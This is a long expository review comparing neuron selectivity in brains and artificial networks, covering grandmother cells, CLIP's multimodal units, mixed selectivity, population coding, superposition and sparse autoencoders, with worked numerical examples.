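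Another common method is to use an algorithm to generate images that activate a unit as strongly as possible, then test whether people recognise anything in them. Gale and colleagues showed such images to volunteers. For 59% of the output units, which training assigns to named categories, at least 80% of the volunteers saw an object. The same was true of only 3 to 4% of units in the two hidden layers tested. Even when people agreed, other measures could give a different result. For one hidden unit, volunteers saw dogs in the images and the photograph that activated it most was of a retriever, but the category with the highest mean activation was "monitor".

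Gale and colleagues also examined units that earlier work had labelled as bus detectors in two later networks, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. None of the three they plotted reached a precision of 75%, and one had a precision of zero. They acknowledge that what counts as a detector is partly a matter of terminology. A unit could be called a detector if, at some threshold, it had more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, but they considered 8% too low.

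### Recurrent networks that hold several words at once

Jeffrey Bowers, who defended grandmother cells against the PDP theorists and was one of Gale's co-authors, had earlier found fully selective units in a different kind of network. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), he and his colleagues trained a recurrent network, whose hidden units feed back into one another so that activity persists over time. When the network had to hold several words at once, it learned such units for letters and words, and it learned more of them as the number of words increased. It learned distributed codes instead when trained on one word at a time, according to *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces?* (2014), a University of Bristol press release on the study.

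Bowers's explanation is that distributed patterns become ambiguous when they are active together. Suppose a network has four units and represents CAT by activating units 1 and 2, DOG by 3 and 4, SUN by 1 and 3, and HAT by 2 and 4. Each word has a unique pattern, but CAT and DOG together activate all four units, as do SUN and HAT, so the two pairs can't be told apart from the activations. A network with one unit for each word avoids this ambiguity, which psychologists call the superposition catastrophe. The catastrophe concerns items that are active at the same time, unlike the superposition of features in AI models.

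Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, tested when selective units appear. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to repeat words, either one at a time or in lists of up to nine that it had to repeat in order. Each word combined one of ten opening consonants, one of ten vowels and one of ten final consonants, giving 1,000 possible words. They trained the network on either 30 or 300 of these.

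They scored a unit's selectivity for a letter by taking its lowest activation for any word with that letter and subtracting its highest activation for any word without it. A positive score means the unit is localist for the letter. Selective units appeared only when the network trained on lists from the 300-word vocabulary. In that condition, 14 of the 30 letters had a unit that scored about 0.5 or more. One unit had an activation near 1 for words containing K and near 0 for all other words. The result held when they repeated the training five times.

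A network that knows only 30 words may be able to resolve an ambiguous blend of words by guessing the most likely familiar ones. Guessing fails for words it has never seen, and the network trained on lists of 30 words could hardly recall any new ones. With 300 words, too many combinations fit each blend for guessing to work, so the network learned separate units for letters and could then recall new words well. This conflicts with the usual view in parallel distributed processing (PDP) that networks need distributed codes to generalise.

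The input layer already had one unit for each letter, which may have made letter units easy to learn. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on single words used the same inputs and produced no selective units. Selective units were also not always necessary. Removing the most selective unit, which scored 0.99 for the letter *i*, caused no errors on words containing that letter, but removing another *i* unit that scored 0.42 made the network fail on all of them.

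AlexNet identifies one image at a time, so its lack of localist units fits Bowers's account. However, Gale and colleagues point out that the recurrent networks were far smaller, which might explain the contrast instead. They also mention reports of highly selective units in image-generating networks, which do not face the superposition catastrophe.

### Units in CLIP that respond to pictures and words

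The closest artificial counterparts of the Jennifer Aniston cell come from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found a unit in the image-processing part of CLIP that responded to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to pictures of the word "spider". They found no Jennifer Aniston unit, but a unit for the television series *Friends* responded to her.

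Researchers sampled 50 units in a late layer and looked at the images and words that activated each one most. They judged 76% of the units interpretable, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points. Another 18% were polysemantic, with several unrelated meanings that each made sense. The researchers could not interpret the remaining 6%.

The researchers found a unit for Donald Trump in every CLIP model they studied. They labelled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. Of the images that drove it more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to Trump. Like precision, this figure describes only the strongest activations. It does not measure the hit rate, which is the share of Trump-related images that activate the unit strongly. The unit also responded, though more weakly, to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

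Human concept cells usually respond about equally to associated things, so in this respect the Trump unit is closer to Bowers's idea of a localist unit than they are. Goh and colleagues still avoid the term "grandmother neuron" because their units respond to so many associated things. They compare the units to topics instead. They also note that CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of units rather than a single unit for each.

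CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI reports in its article *Multimodal neurons* that it searched for a San Francisco unit and found none. The company suspects that the information lies in a direction across many units or in some more complicated pattern.

In *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks* (2025), an image network trained with language had more category-selective units than one trained on images alone, but those units were less specific and responded less strongly. The same pattern appeared in CLIP. Captions teach CLIP to group images by meaning, but these results are mixed evidence that this is why it has units for concepts.

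### When a unit's meaning depends on the data set

When a researcher interprets a unit from the examples that activate it most, the interpretation also depends on the data set those examples come from. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed this for BERT, an early transformer language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). When they looked at the sentences from one data set that most activated a unit in BERT's final layer, the unit seemed to encode a simple concept. When they used a different data set with the same, unmodified model, the unit seemed to encode something else. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes the concepts from different data sets as entirely unrelated.

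A unit's activation might rise with both legal language and mentions of food. The sentences that activated it most would be the most heavily legal ones in a collection of court rulings, but would all be about food in a collection of recipes. Each list would look consistent, so a researcher who saw only one would have no reason to suspect a second meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore distinguish concepts that hold within one data set from concepts that hold globally.

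Using more varied text reduces the risk. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies units that promote one specific next token, and argues that they probably behave consistently across contexts. The researchers took their examples from the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources, and the examples for their units came from at least two of those sources. They accept that the illusion could still arise if a unit reached its highest activations only in one kind of text.

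### Shared units in larger models

AlexNet and BERT are small and old by current standards. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) examined how selectivity changes with size in language models of up to 30 billion weights and vision models of up to 5 billion. They focused on "Rosetta neurons", units that recur in separately trained models. To find them, they ran the same inputs through two models and correlated the activations of every unit in one with those of every unit in the other. Two units match if each is the other's closest counterpart.

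Larger models have more of these shared units, but as a smaller fraction of their total units. The table gives some of the results for pairs of Pythia language models that differed only in their random starting point.

| Units in each model | Shared before training | Shared after training | Share of all units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 17% |
| 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12% |
| 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 9% |
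| 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5% |

Across model families, the number of shared units grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units would have about four times as many shared ones. The untrained models had few shared units, which shows that the matching method doesn't produce the trend by itself.

Shared units also became more selective as models grew, while other units did not. For language models, Dravid and colleagues measured whether a unit's output favoured a few tokens or was spread over the whole vocabulary. For vision models, they gave GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated a unit and asked whether a single visual feature explained them. The proportion of units that passed this test rose with model size among shared units and fell among the others. Fewer units passed when GPT-5.4 was given more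 images, although the gap between the two groups remained. The percentage of "single-concept" units in a model therefore depends partly on how many examples are used to judge each unit.

Dravid and colleagues explain the trend as a division of limited capacity. They rank the features a model could represent by importance, and assume that the importance wᵣ of the feature at rank r falls in proportion to 1/rᵝ, with β greater than 1. They define sᵣ as the strength of feature r in the unit that represents it best, relative to everything else mixed into that unit. A model with N units then chooses the values of sᵣ that

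maximise Σ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that separating out a badly mixed feature is worth more than further purifying a clean one. In the solution, each feature above a cut-off rank r₀ gets sᵣ = (r₀/r)ᵝ − 1 and all the others get approximately zero, which leaves them spread across polysemantic units. The cut-off grows in proportion to N^(1/β).

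If β is 2, a model with four times as many units isolates about twice as many features, so the isolated features take up half as large a fraction of its units. The features that the smaller model already isolated become about four times as clean, measured by 1 + sᵣ. This prediction matches the observed pattern, but it depends on the assumed decline in importance. The researchers' simulations support the mathematics and the matching method, but they don't show that real models divide their capacity this way, because the researchers built the predicted values of sᵣ into the simulated units.

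The most direct test of a single unit's selectivity used computer code. Dravid and colleagues took two units from Pythia-6.9B, one shared and one not, that both activated most strongly on JavaScript. They used each unit to pick out JavaScript from a collection of functions in six programming languages, and scored the results with F1, which combines the hit rate with the share of selected functions that really were JavaScript. The shared unit scored 0.98, so both figures were at least 96%. The other scored 0.09, compared with 0.06 for random selection. The units' top examples therefore did not reveal how differently they would perform as JavaScript detectors. The test only required the shared unit to tell JavaScript from five other languages, and it averaged the activation over a whole function, so it does not establish that the unit responds to nothing else.

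Shared units, as a group, also matter for the model's predictions. In Pythia-160M, 2,672 of the 36,864 units matched a unit in GPT-2. Ablating them, by setting their activations to zero, sharply raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Ablating the same number of unshared units from the same layers did much less damage. The result does not show that any one of the shared units is important because it is selective.

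DINOv3, a vision model whose training puts extra constraints on its internal representations, did not follow this trend and showed no steady growth in shared units. Dravid and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of a single-concept unit. For example, a unit that responds to cats and dogs could count as representing one concept (mammal) or two (cat and dog).

### A search in medical data

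Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, searched TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, for units that stand for a single concept. They gave it records of emergency-department patients and four tasks, such as predicting whether a patient would die in hospital. They used diagnostic codes as the concepts. To measure a unit's selectivity, they divided its association with one code by its total association with all the codes, so a grandmother cell would score close to 1.

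The highest score was 0.73, for a unit associated with congenital malformations. The best unit was statistically significant on only two of the four tasks, and Knauer and Rodner concluded that they had found no grandmother cells. Even the top unit's label is doubtful, because in patients with congenital malformations, the inputs most informative about its activation were recent intensive-care admissions, heart rate and an underactive thyroid.

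In a follow-up on a newer version of TabPFN, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026, *ConceptTracer*) found that fewer than 1% of units had a significant and selective association with any diagnosis code. They also point out that a unit's selectivity score depends on how many concepts the researcher includes. A unit equally associated with every code would score 1/24, or about 4%, on their list of 24 broad diagnoses, but only 0.3% on their list of 354 narrow ones. Selectivity scores from studies that use different lists are therefore not comparable.

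### Category-selective units and the human cortex

Some regions of the human visual cortex respond more to faces, places, bodies or written words than to other things. Neuroscientists locate these regions with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow and so reflects the combined activity of many neurons. In *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) tested 35 artificial networks with the standard set of images for finding such regions. They found category-selective units in every trained network but in none of the untrained ones.

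They then compared the responses of these units with those of nine brain regions in eight people, using 515 photographs. Responses in one person's brain regions predicted those in another's with a median correlation of 0.71 for overall responses and 0.47 for detailed patterns. For the networks, the figures were 0.56 and 0.21, and no network matched the level of agreement between people. A network could predict the brain regions' responses without its category-selective units, and those units could not predict the responses on their own.

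In the human brain, the face area responds about as strongly to animal faces as to human ones, the place area responds less to scenes that contain people, and the body area is only weakly sensitive to clothing. The networks' face, place and body units showed none of these patterns.

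## How is information read when it is spread over many units?

Suppose one neuron fires when a monkey sees face A or B, and another fires when it sees face B or C. Neither neuron's firing identifies the face on its own, but the pattern across both does. Only the first fires for A, both fire for B, and only the second fires for C.

A third neuron that receives signals from these two can respond to only one face. If it multiplies the first signal by 1 and the second by −1, and fires when the total exceeds 0.5, it fires only for A. If it multiplies both signals by 1 and fires when the total exceeds 1.5, it fires only for B. Neuroscientists call this combination of a weighted sum and a threshold a linear readout. It is a simple model of how one neuron could extract information from many others, and many decoders and probes work the same way.

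Real face cells have graded responses. *Cortical coding* (Edmund Rolls, 2017) describes a neuron in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex that responded strongly to three faces, less to some others, and hardly at all to most pictures of other things. In a single half-second trial, its spike count carried 2.2 bits of information about the face it responded to most, but an average of only 0.55 bits across a set of 20 faces. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely options, and identifying one of 20 faces takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. A monkey would therefore need at least eight such neurons, and more if their information overlapped. Rolls reports that information grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, which suggests little overlap. He argues that a receiving neuron could read this code within 20 to 50 milliseconds by multiplying each firing rate by the strength of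 its synapse and summing the results.

### The population vector

The best-known readout of this kind comes from the motor cortex. In *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986) trained monkeys to reach from a central button to one of eight others placed around it in three dimensions. Of the 282 neurons they recorded, 224 had a preferred direction of movement, and their firing fell off gradually as the movement turned away from it:

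rate = b + k cos θ

Here b is the neuron's baseline rate, k is the strength of its tuning, and θ is the angle between the movement and the preferred direction. The tuning was so broad that a neuron's rate changed with movements in almost any direction. The researchers found no neurons that responded to only one or two neighbouring directions.

To read the direction from the whole population, they gave each neuron an arrow along its preferred direction. The arrow's length was the neuron's change from baseline, and if the rate fell below baseline, the arrow pointed the opposite way. The sum of the arrows is the population vector:

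P = Σ (rateᵢ − bᵢ) Cᵢ

where Cᵢ is an arrow of length 1 in neuron i's preferred direction. As a two-dimensional example, take three neurons with b = 20 and k = 10, and a movement at 30 degrees.

| Preferred direction | Firing rate | Change from baseline | Contribution (x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 28.7 | 8.7 | (8.7, 0) |
| 120° | 20.0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 240° | 11.3 | −8.7 | (4.3, 7.5) |
| Sum | | | (13.0, 7.5) |

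The sum points at 30 degrees, the direction of the movement, and the neuron that fired least contributed as much to it as the one that fired most. The first neuron alone could not have distinguished this movement from one at −30 degrees, because its rate would be 28.7 for both.

The method depends on preferred directions that cover the space evenly. If the population had only two neurons, with preferred directions of 0 and 60 degrees, a movement at 90 degrees would change their rates by 0 and 8.7, and the population vector would point at 60 degrees instead of 90. In the monkeys, the preferred directions covered the whole range, and the true direction generally lay within the 95% confidence region around the population vector. In related two-dimensional experiments, the vector pointed towards the target before the arm moved, even when the monkey had to wait up to three seconds to move.

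Decoding information accurately from neurons does not show what the neurons are doing or whether the brain uses that information. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* (2016) favours an account in which the population's activity evolves by its own rules to drive the muscles over one in which each neuron represents a direction.

### Mixed selectivity

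The activity of each motor neuron in this example varies with one quantity, the direction of movement. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, instead respond to combinations of several task variables. These mixed responses are hard to interpret, but they can make information easier for a downstream neuron to read.

Miller and Fusi (2013) illustrate this with a task in which an animal sees cue A or B, then picture A′ or B′. It must respond if the two belong together (A with A′, or B with B′). Suppose neuron 1 fires only for cue A and neuron 2 fires only for picture A′.

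| Sequence | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A′ | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| B, B′ | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| A, B′ | 1 | 0 | No |
| B, A′ | 0 | 1 | No |

No linear readout can solve this task. With weights w₁ and w₂, the totals for the two "yes" rows are w₁ + w₂ and 0, and the totals for the two "no" rows are w₁ and w₂. Each pair adds up to w₁ + w₂, so the "yes" totals cannot both be above a threshold while the "no" totals are both below it. Logicians call this problem exclusive-or, or XOR.

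Adding a third neuron that fires only when A′ follows A solves the problem. With weights of −1, −1 and 2, the totals are 0 for both "yes" rows and −1 for both "no" rows, so a threshold of −0.5 separates them. The third neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity, because its response to the combination is not the sum of a response to the cue and a response to the picture. A neuron that simply added those two responses would not help. There are 16 ways to label the four sequences "yes" or "no". A linear readout can produce 14 of them from the first two neurons and all 16 with the third.

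*New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues, 2022) traces the term "mixed selectivity" to 2013 work by Mattia Rigotti and colleagues. Rigotti's team analysed 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys that had to remember two objects and their order. The first object was one of four, and the second was one of the remaining three. The monkeys then did either a recognition task, judging whether a new sequence matched, or a recall task, looking at the two objects in the right order. This gave 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions. One neuron, for example, responded when object C came first, and more strongly in the recognition task.

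The researchers then removed every neuron's ordinary selectivity for one variable at a time. To remove selectivity for task type, they added noise to each neuron's responses until its average response was the same in recall and recognition, while preserving differences between individual conditions. No neuron was then selective for the task by the usual definition, but a decoder could still identify the task from the population. Its accuracy began at chance, rose during the trial as the monkey had more to remember, and was higher when the decoder had more neurons. The same approach recovered the identities of the two objects.

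A pair of invented neurons shows how this is possible.

| | Recall, object A | Recall, object B | Recognition, object A | Recognition, object B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Neuron 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Each neuron averages 5 in both tasks, yet every column is different, so the pair identifies the task. A single weighted sum would not be enough, because its average would also be the same in both tasks, so the decoder has to identify the combination first.

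Rigotti and colleagues also estimated how many of the possible yes-or-no labellings of the 24 conditions a linear readout could produce, and reported the base-2 logarithm of that number as the dimensionality. For the recorded neurons, supplemented with simulated ones that had the same statistics, the dimensionality reached its maximum of 24, or about 17 million labellings. Simulated neurons that each responded to one variable gave fewer than 8 dimensions, or under 256 labellings. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) emphasise that highly specialised neurons prevent a linear readout from producing many of the responses that depend on several variables.

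When the monkeys made mistakes, the dimensionality of the neurons' responses fell, but a decoder could still identify both objects as accurately as on correct trials. The drop came from the nonlinear part of the responses. This suggests that the monkeys remembered the objects but lacked the nonlinear mixing they needed to choose correctly, though this is a correlation and doesn't establish that the mixing drives the choice.

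A population with one dedicated neuron for each of the 24 conditions would also reach the maximum dimensionality, so Rigotti and colleagues had to rule this out by checking that their neurons responded to many conditions. Something closer to dedicated neurons does occur in mice. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023) reports cells that combined a remembered cue with a visual one by responding to a single type of trial. Relatively few of these cells were enough to represent the direction of the reward.

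Mixed selectivity can arise without learning. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* (2016) found it in 99.9% of the 1,000 units in a simulated reservoir, a network with fixed random connections. Learning may even reduce it. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded 376 neurons as two monkeys learned an XOR rule from scratch. A blue stimulus followed by a square predicted a reward, as did a green stimulus followed by a diamond, but the other two combinations did not.

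Early in training, the neurons mixed colour, shape and their combination at random, and a decoder could read all three. By the last stage, colour and shape had become harder to decode, but the combination that predicted the reward was as easy to decode as before. When the researchers introduced new stimuli, the population came to represent the rule in the same format for old and new ones. Random mixing may therefore suit an animal that does not yet know which combinations matter, whereas a simpler code makes it easier to apply a known rule to new cases. This is compatible with Rigotti's result, because those monkeys had to track several variables throughout.

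### The population doctrine

As recording methods improved, many neuroscientists began to focus on explaining populations of neurons rather than single neurons. *Towards the neural population doctrine* describes a trend towards seeing populations as "the essential unit of computation in many brain regions". In *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, Ebitz and Hayden (2021) expect this approach to bring new insight into attention, working memory, decision-making and learning.

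Researchers typically plot the population's activity at each moment as a point, with one axis for each neuron. As the animal performs a task, the point traces a path, often confined to a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. Researchers explain behaviour by the shape of that surface and the rules that govern how the point moves. *Population-Level Representations and Computations Afford Causal Explanations* (2026) notes that philosophers have paid little attention to whether such abstract descriptions explain anything.

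Vaccari and colleagues accept the population approach but argue that it cannot replace the study of single neurons, because single neurons carry out the computation. In one of their examples, a paralysed patient with electrodes in the parietal cortex imagined or attempted movements of the left or right hand or shoulder. Different groups of neurons represented the hand and the shoulder. Within each group, neurons randomly mixed information about the side of the body and whether the movement was imagined or attempted. A decoder might have read all three variables equally well from a population that mixed them all, so its accuracy alone would not have revealed the grouping.

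*Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input* (2016) points out that in the brain, it is neurons that receive complex patterns of simultaneous signals. A neuron can use signals only from the cells that connect to it, whereas an experimenter's decoder can use every recorded cell. A theory of a population code therefore has to specify which neurons receive the code and how they weight its signals.

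Vaccari and colleagues warn that a neuron that seems "pure" may be a "mixed" one that nobody has tested on enough variables. The classification also depends on which variables the researcher chooses. Wójcik's late-stage neurons are mixed if the variables are colour and shape, but pure if the variable is whether a reward is coming.

### Three features in two units

In AI, superposition offers another explanation for units that respond to unrelated things. Suppose a model represents three features with only two units, whose activations can be positive or negative, like the entries of the residual stream. It can represent the features as arrows of length 1 at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. When one feature is active with a strength of 1, the units' activations are the coordinates of its arrow.

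A later layer can read the features back by measuring how far the activations lie along each of the three arrows and replacing negative results with zero. For feature 2, it calculates −0.5 × unit 1 + 0.87 × unit 2. The table gives the results after this replacement.

| Active features | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Readout of 1 | Readout of 2 | Readout of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
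| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, the readout recovers its strength exactly. The other two readouts are −0.5 before the threshold, which sets them to zero. When features 1 and 2 are both active at full strength, each reduces the other's readout by half. If feature 2 has a strength of only 0.4, its readout is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which the threshold sets to zero, so feature 2 disappears. When all three features are equally active, they cancel out and every readout is zero.

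Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at once. If each of the three features is independently active on 5% of inputs, only about 5% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active on half of inputs, that share is 57%. Larger models have more room for directions that are nearly perpendicular. In a stream with 1,000 entries, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.03 in size, compared with 0.5 in this example, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

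A researcher who plotted tuning curves for these two units would miss feature 3, because it pushes both units below zero and would never appear among their most activating inputs. The researcher could easily and wrongly conclude that each unit stands for one feature, since feature 1 activates unit 1 most and feature 2 activates unit 2 most.

Turning all three arrows by 60 degrees leads to a different mistake. Unit 1 now has an activation of 0.5 for feature 1, −1 for feature 2 and 0.5 for feature 3, so it looks polysemantic. But the readout works exactly as before if it is turned by the same angle. Turning the arrows changes the units' tuning, because tuning depends on how the arrows line up with the axes, but it leaves the information intact.

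Sharkey and colleagues cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex, alongside studies of artificial networks, as evidence that single neurons respond to several kinds of feature. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, makes the stronger claim that biological neurons typically encode several concepts in superposition. The prefrontal results do not establish superposition in the sense used here, which is packing more features into a layer than it has dimensions. Rigotti's team recorded 237 neurons and tested three variables in 24 conditions, so the neurons far outnumbered both. Neurons can also respond to several features because of nonlinear mixing, which adds dimensions so that a simple readout can separate more combinations. Both nonlinear mixing and superposition produce units with confusing tuning curves, so you can't tell from a tuning curve alone which one is present.

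### Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders

If features lie along overlapping directions, a researcher has to find those directions without knowing them in advance. The most popular method comes from neuroscience. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of image elements that could reproduce any small patch of a natural photograph by adding together a few of them. The elements they learned were edges at particular positions and angles, much like the receptive fields of Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells. Olshausen and Field suggested that V1 might use this strategy, called sparse coding.

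Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trace sparse autoencoders back to this work. Instead of patches of photographs, a sparse autoencoder reproduces the activations of a language model. It has two parts, an encoder that turns a list of activations **x** into feature strengths **f**, and a decoder that turns these back into an approximation **x̂**:

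**f** = σ(W_enc **x** + **b**_enc)

**x̂** = W_dec **f** + **b**_dec

The function σ sets negative values to zero. Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one learned feature, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the feature strengths. There are usually many more features than activations. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

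The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, so training favours descriptions that use few of them. A larger λ makes the description sparser but less accurate. Researchers fix the length of each direction at 1, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features for each input. Olshausen and Field's method searched for the best combination of elements for each new patch, whereas a trained encoder computes the feature strengths in one step.

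Neuroscientists now use similar networks on brain recordings. Ba and his collaborators built one that separates the activity of single neurons into overlapping components. In dopamine neurons, it distinguished responses to a stimulus's value from responses to its salience, or how much it stands out. Ba asks whether components found in this way are the true ones, a question that also arises for language models.

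### Barlow's doctrine in a new basis?

A successful sparse autoencoder gives a description much like Barlow's, with few elements active at once and each highly informative, but the elements are directions instead of neurons. If these directions were real components of the model, a researcher could interpret them one by one, as Konorski hoped to do with gnostic units.

The sparseness itself is weak evidence for this, because the training method imposes it. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied autoencoders with 16,384 features that keep exactly 64 active for each token, whatever the model's own code is like. The 64 active features accounted for about 89% of the variance in the activations of GPT-2, an early language model, which is more informative. The activations must have some structure that a sparse description can use, but other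 descriptions might use it just as well.

Barlow's neurons also exist whether or not anyone records them, and two laboratories that study the same cell are studying the same thing. Leask and colleagues argue that learned features would have to be unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into simpler features) to play the same role as these neurons. They call a set of features with all three properties canonical.

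### Features that change with the size of the autoencoder

Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2, then inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Adding a feature usually improved the reconstruction if its direction was unlike any that the smaller autoencoder already had, which implies that smaller autoencoders are incomplete. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no counterpart in the autoencoder with 768.

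Other features of the larger autoencoders resembled existing ones, and adding them made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information. Some resembled several smaller features at once, as if training had combined them. The sparsity penalty can cause this. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes along perpendicular directions. An autoencoder with six features can represent a blue square by activating "blue" and "square" with a strength of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. An autoencoder with nine features can have one for each combination, so it can represent the same square by activating "blue square" with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The second representation is sparser even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

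To test whether larger autoencoders contain such combinations, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 learned features. It described each one using about four of 2,304 simpler features. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

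This is good evidence that many features are not atomic, but it doesn't establish that the simpler features are the true atoms. They accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the second autoencoder is itself biased toward sparse descriptions. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the autoencoder size that suits the task.

### Features that change with the random seed

Even two autoencoders of the same size can learn different features. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. With further training,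 the unstable share fell and levelled off at around 8%.

The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and more often responded to fragments of words. To allow for the difference in frequency, the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

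Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other runs, but the regions they occupied did. The main directions that spanned the unstable features in one run also captured those in other runs well. However, these regions had an effective dimension about 60% as large as the whole stream, and two unrelated regions of that size would also overlap a great deal. More convincing evidence is that a classifier that learned to pick out unstable features by their directions in one run did almost as well in other runs.

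The three-feature example shows how a region can reappear across runs even when its features do not. Arrows at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can describe any point in the plane with at most two arrows active, and so can arrows at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Arrows from different sets are at least 60 degrees apart, so their cosine is never above 0.5 and none would count as a match. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, including 20 features in a single plane. Their autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowded features can cause instability, but they may not account for all of it in GPT-2.

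Instability also depends on the type of autoencoder. A version with the penalty described above had only 0.3% unstable features at a similar level of sparsity, but it explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. Gerasimov and colleagues could avoid most of this loss by pooling features from several runs, starting a new autoencoder from those that reappeared most often, and training it briefly.

A feature can be stable without being a natural part of the model, because a training method could make the same arbitrary choice every time. Instability is still a useful warning, particularly because even networks with random weights can yield plausible descriptions of features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the prefrontal recordings and these autoencoder results to argue that researchers should treat the choice between units, features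 and larger structures as a hypothesis. When a feature appears in only one run, the region it belongs to may be a better candidate than the feature itself.

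## Does finding information in a network show that the network uses it?

A decoder or probe can recover a variable from a network's activity even if no later part of the network uses it. In the small network that detects plus signs, for example, a probe can tell vertical from horizontal bars by subtracting one first-layer activation from the other. The second-layer unit adds the two activations, so only their total affects it. For the plus sign, changing the activations from (3, 3) to (4, 2) moves the probe's reading from 0 to 2 but leaves the second-layer unit's activation at 1. If that unit is the network's only output, the network carries information about orientation without using it.

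Likewise, if a single unit responds strongly to pictures of beds, that doesn't show that the network needs the unit in order to recognise bedrooms.

### The decoder's dictum

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) gave the name "decoder's dictum" to the idea that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They take "represents" to mean that the activity carries the information and has a function in the brain because it does so. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) similarly define representation as activity that serves to convey information to other regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour.

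Most decoders are linear readouts of a kind that a neuron could also perform, so it seems reasonable that other brain areas could read whatever the decoder reads. This makes the dictum appealing, but Ritchie and colleagues argue that the inference fails because researchers rarely know which information the decoder relied on, and so can't assume that the brain relies on it too.

Their main example is V1, the primary visual cortex, where neuroscientists understand fairly well how neurons represent the angle of an edge. A decoder can also read this angle from fMRI scans of V1, but it is unclear how. Cells that prefer similar angles sit together in narrow columns, and fMRI measures activity in voxels, blocks of brain usually more than 2 millimetres across, which are too coarse to resolve the columns. Each voxel may happen to contain slightly more cells for some angles than for others, and the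 decoder may combine these small biases. The decoder could also be using larger-scale biases in how V1 maps the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the stimulus. In each case, it would be reading something other than the pattern across columns that the brain is thought to use.

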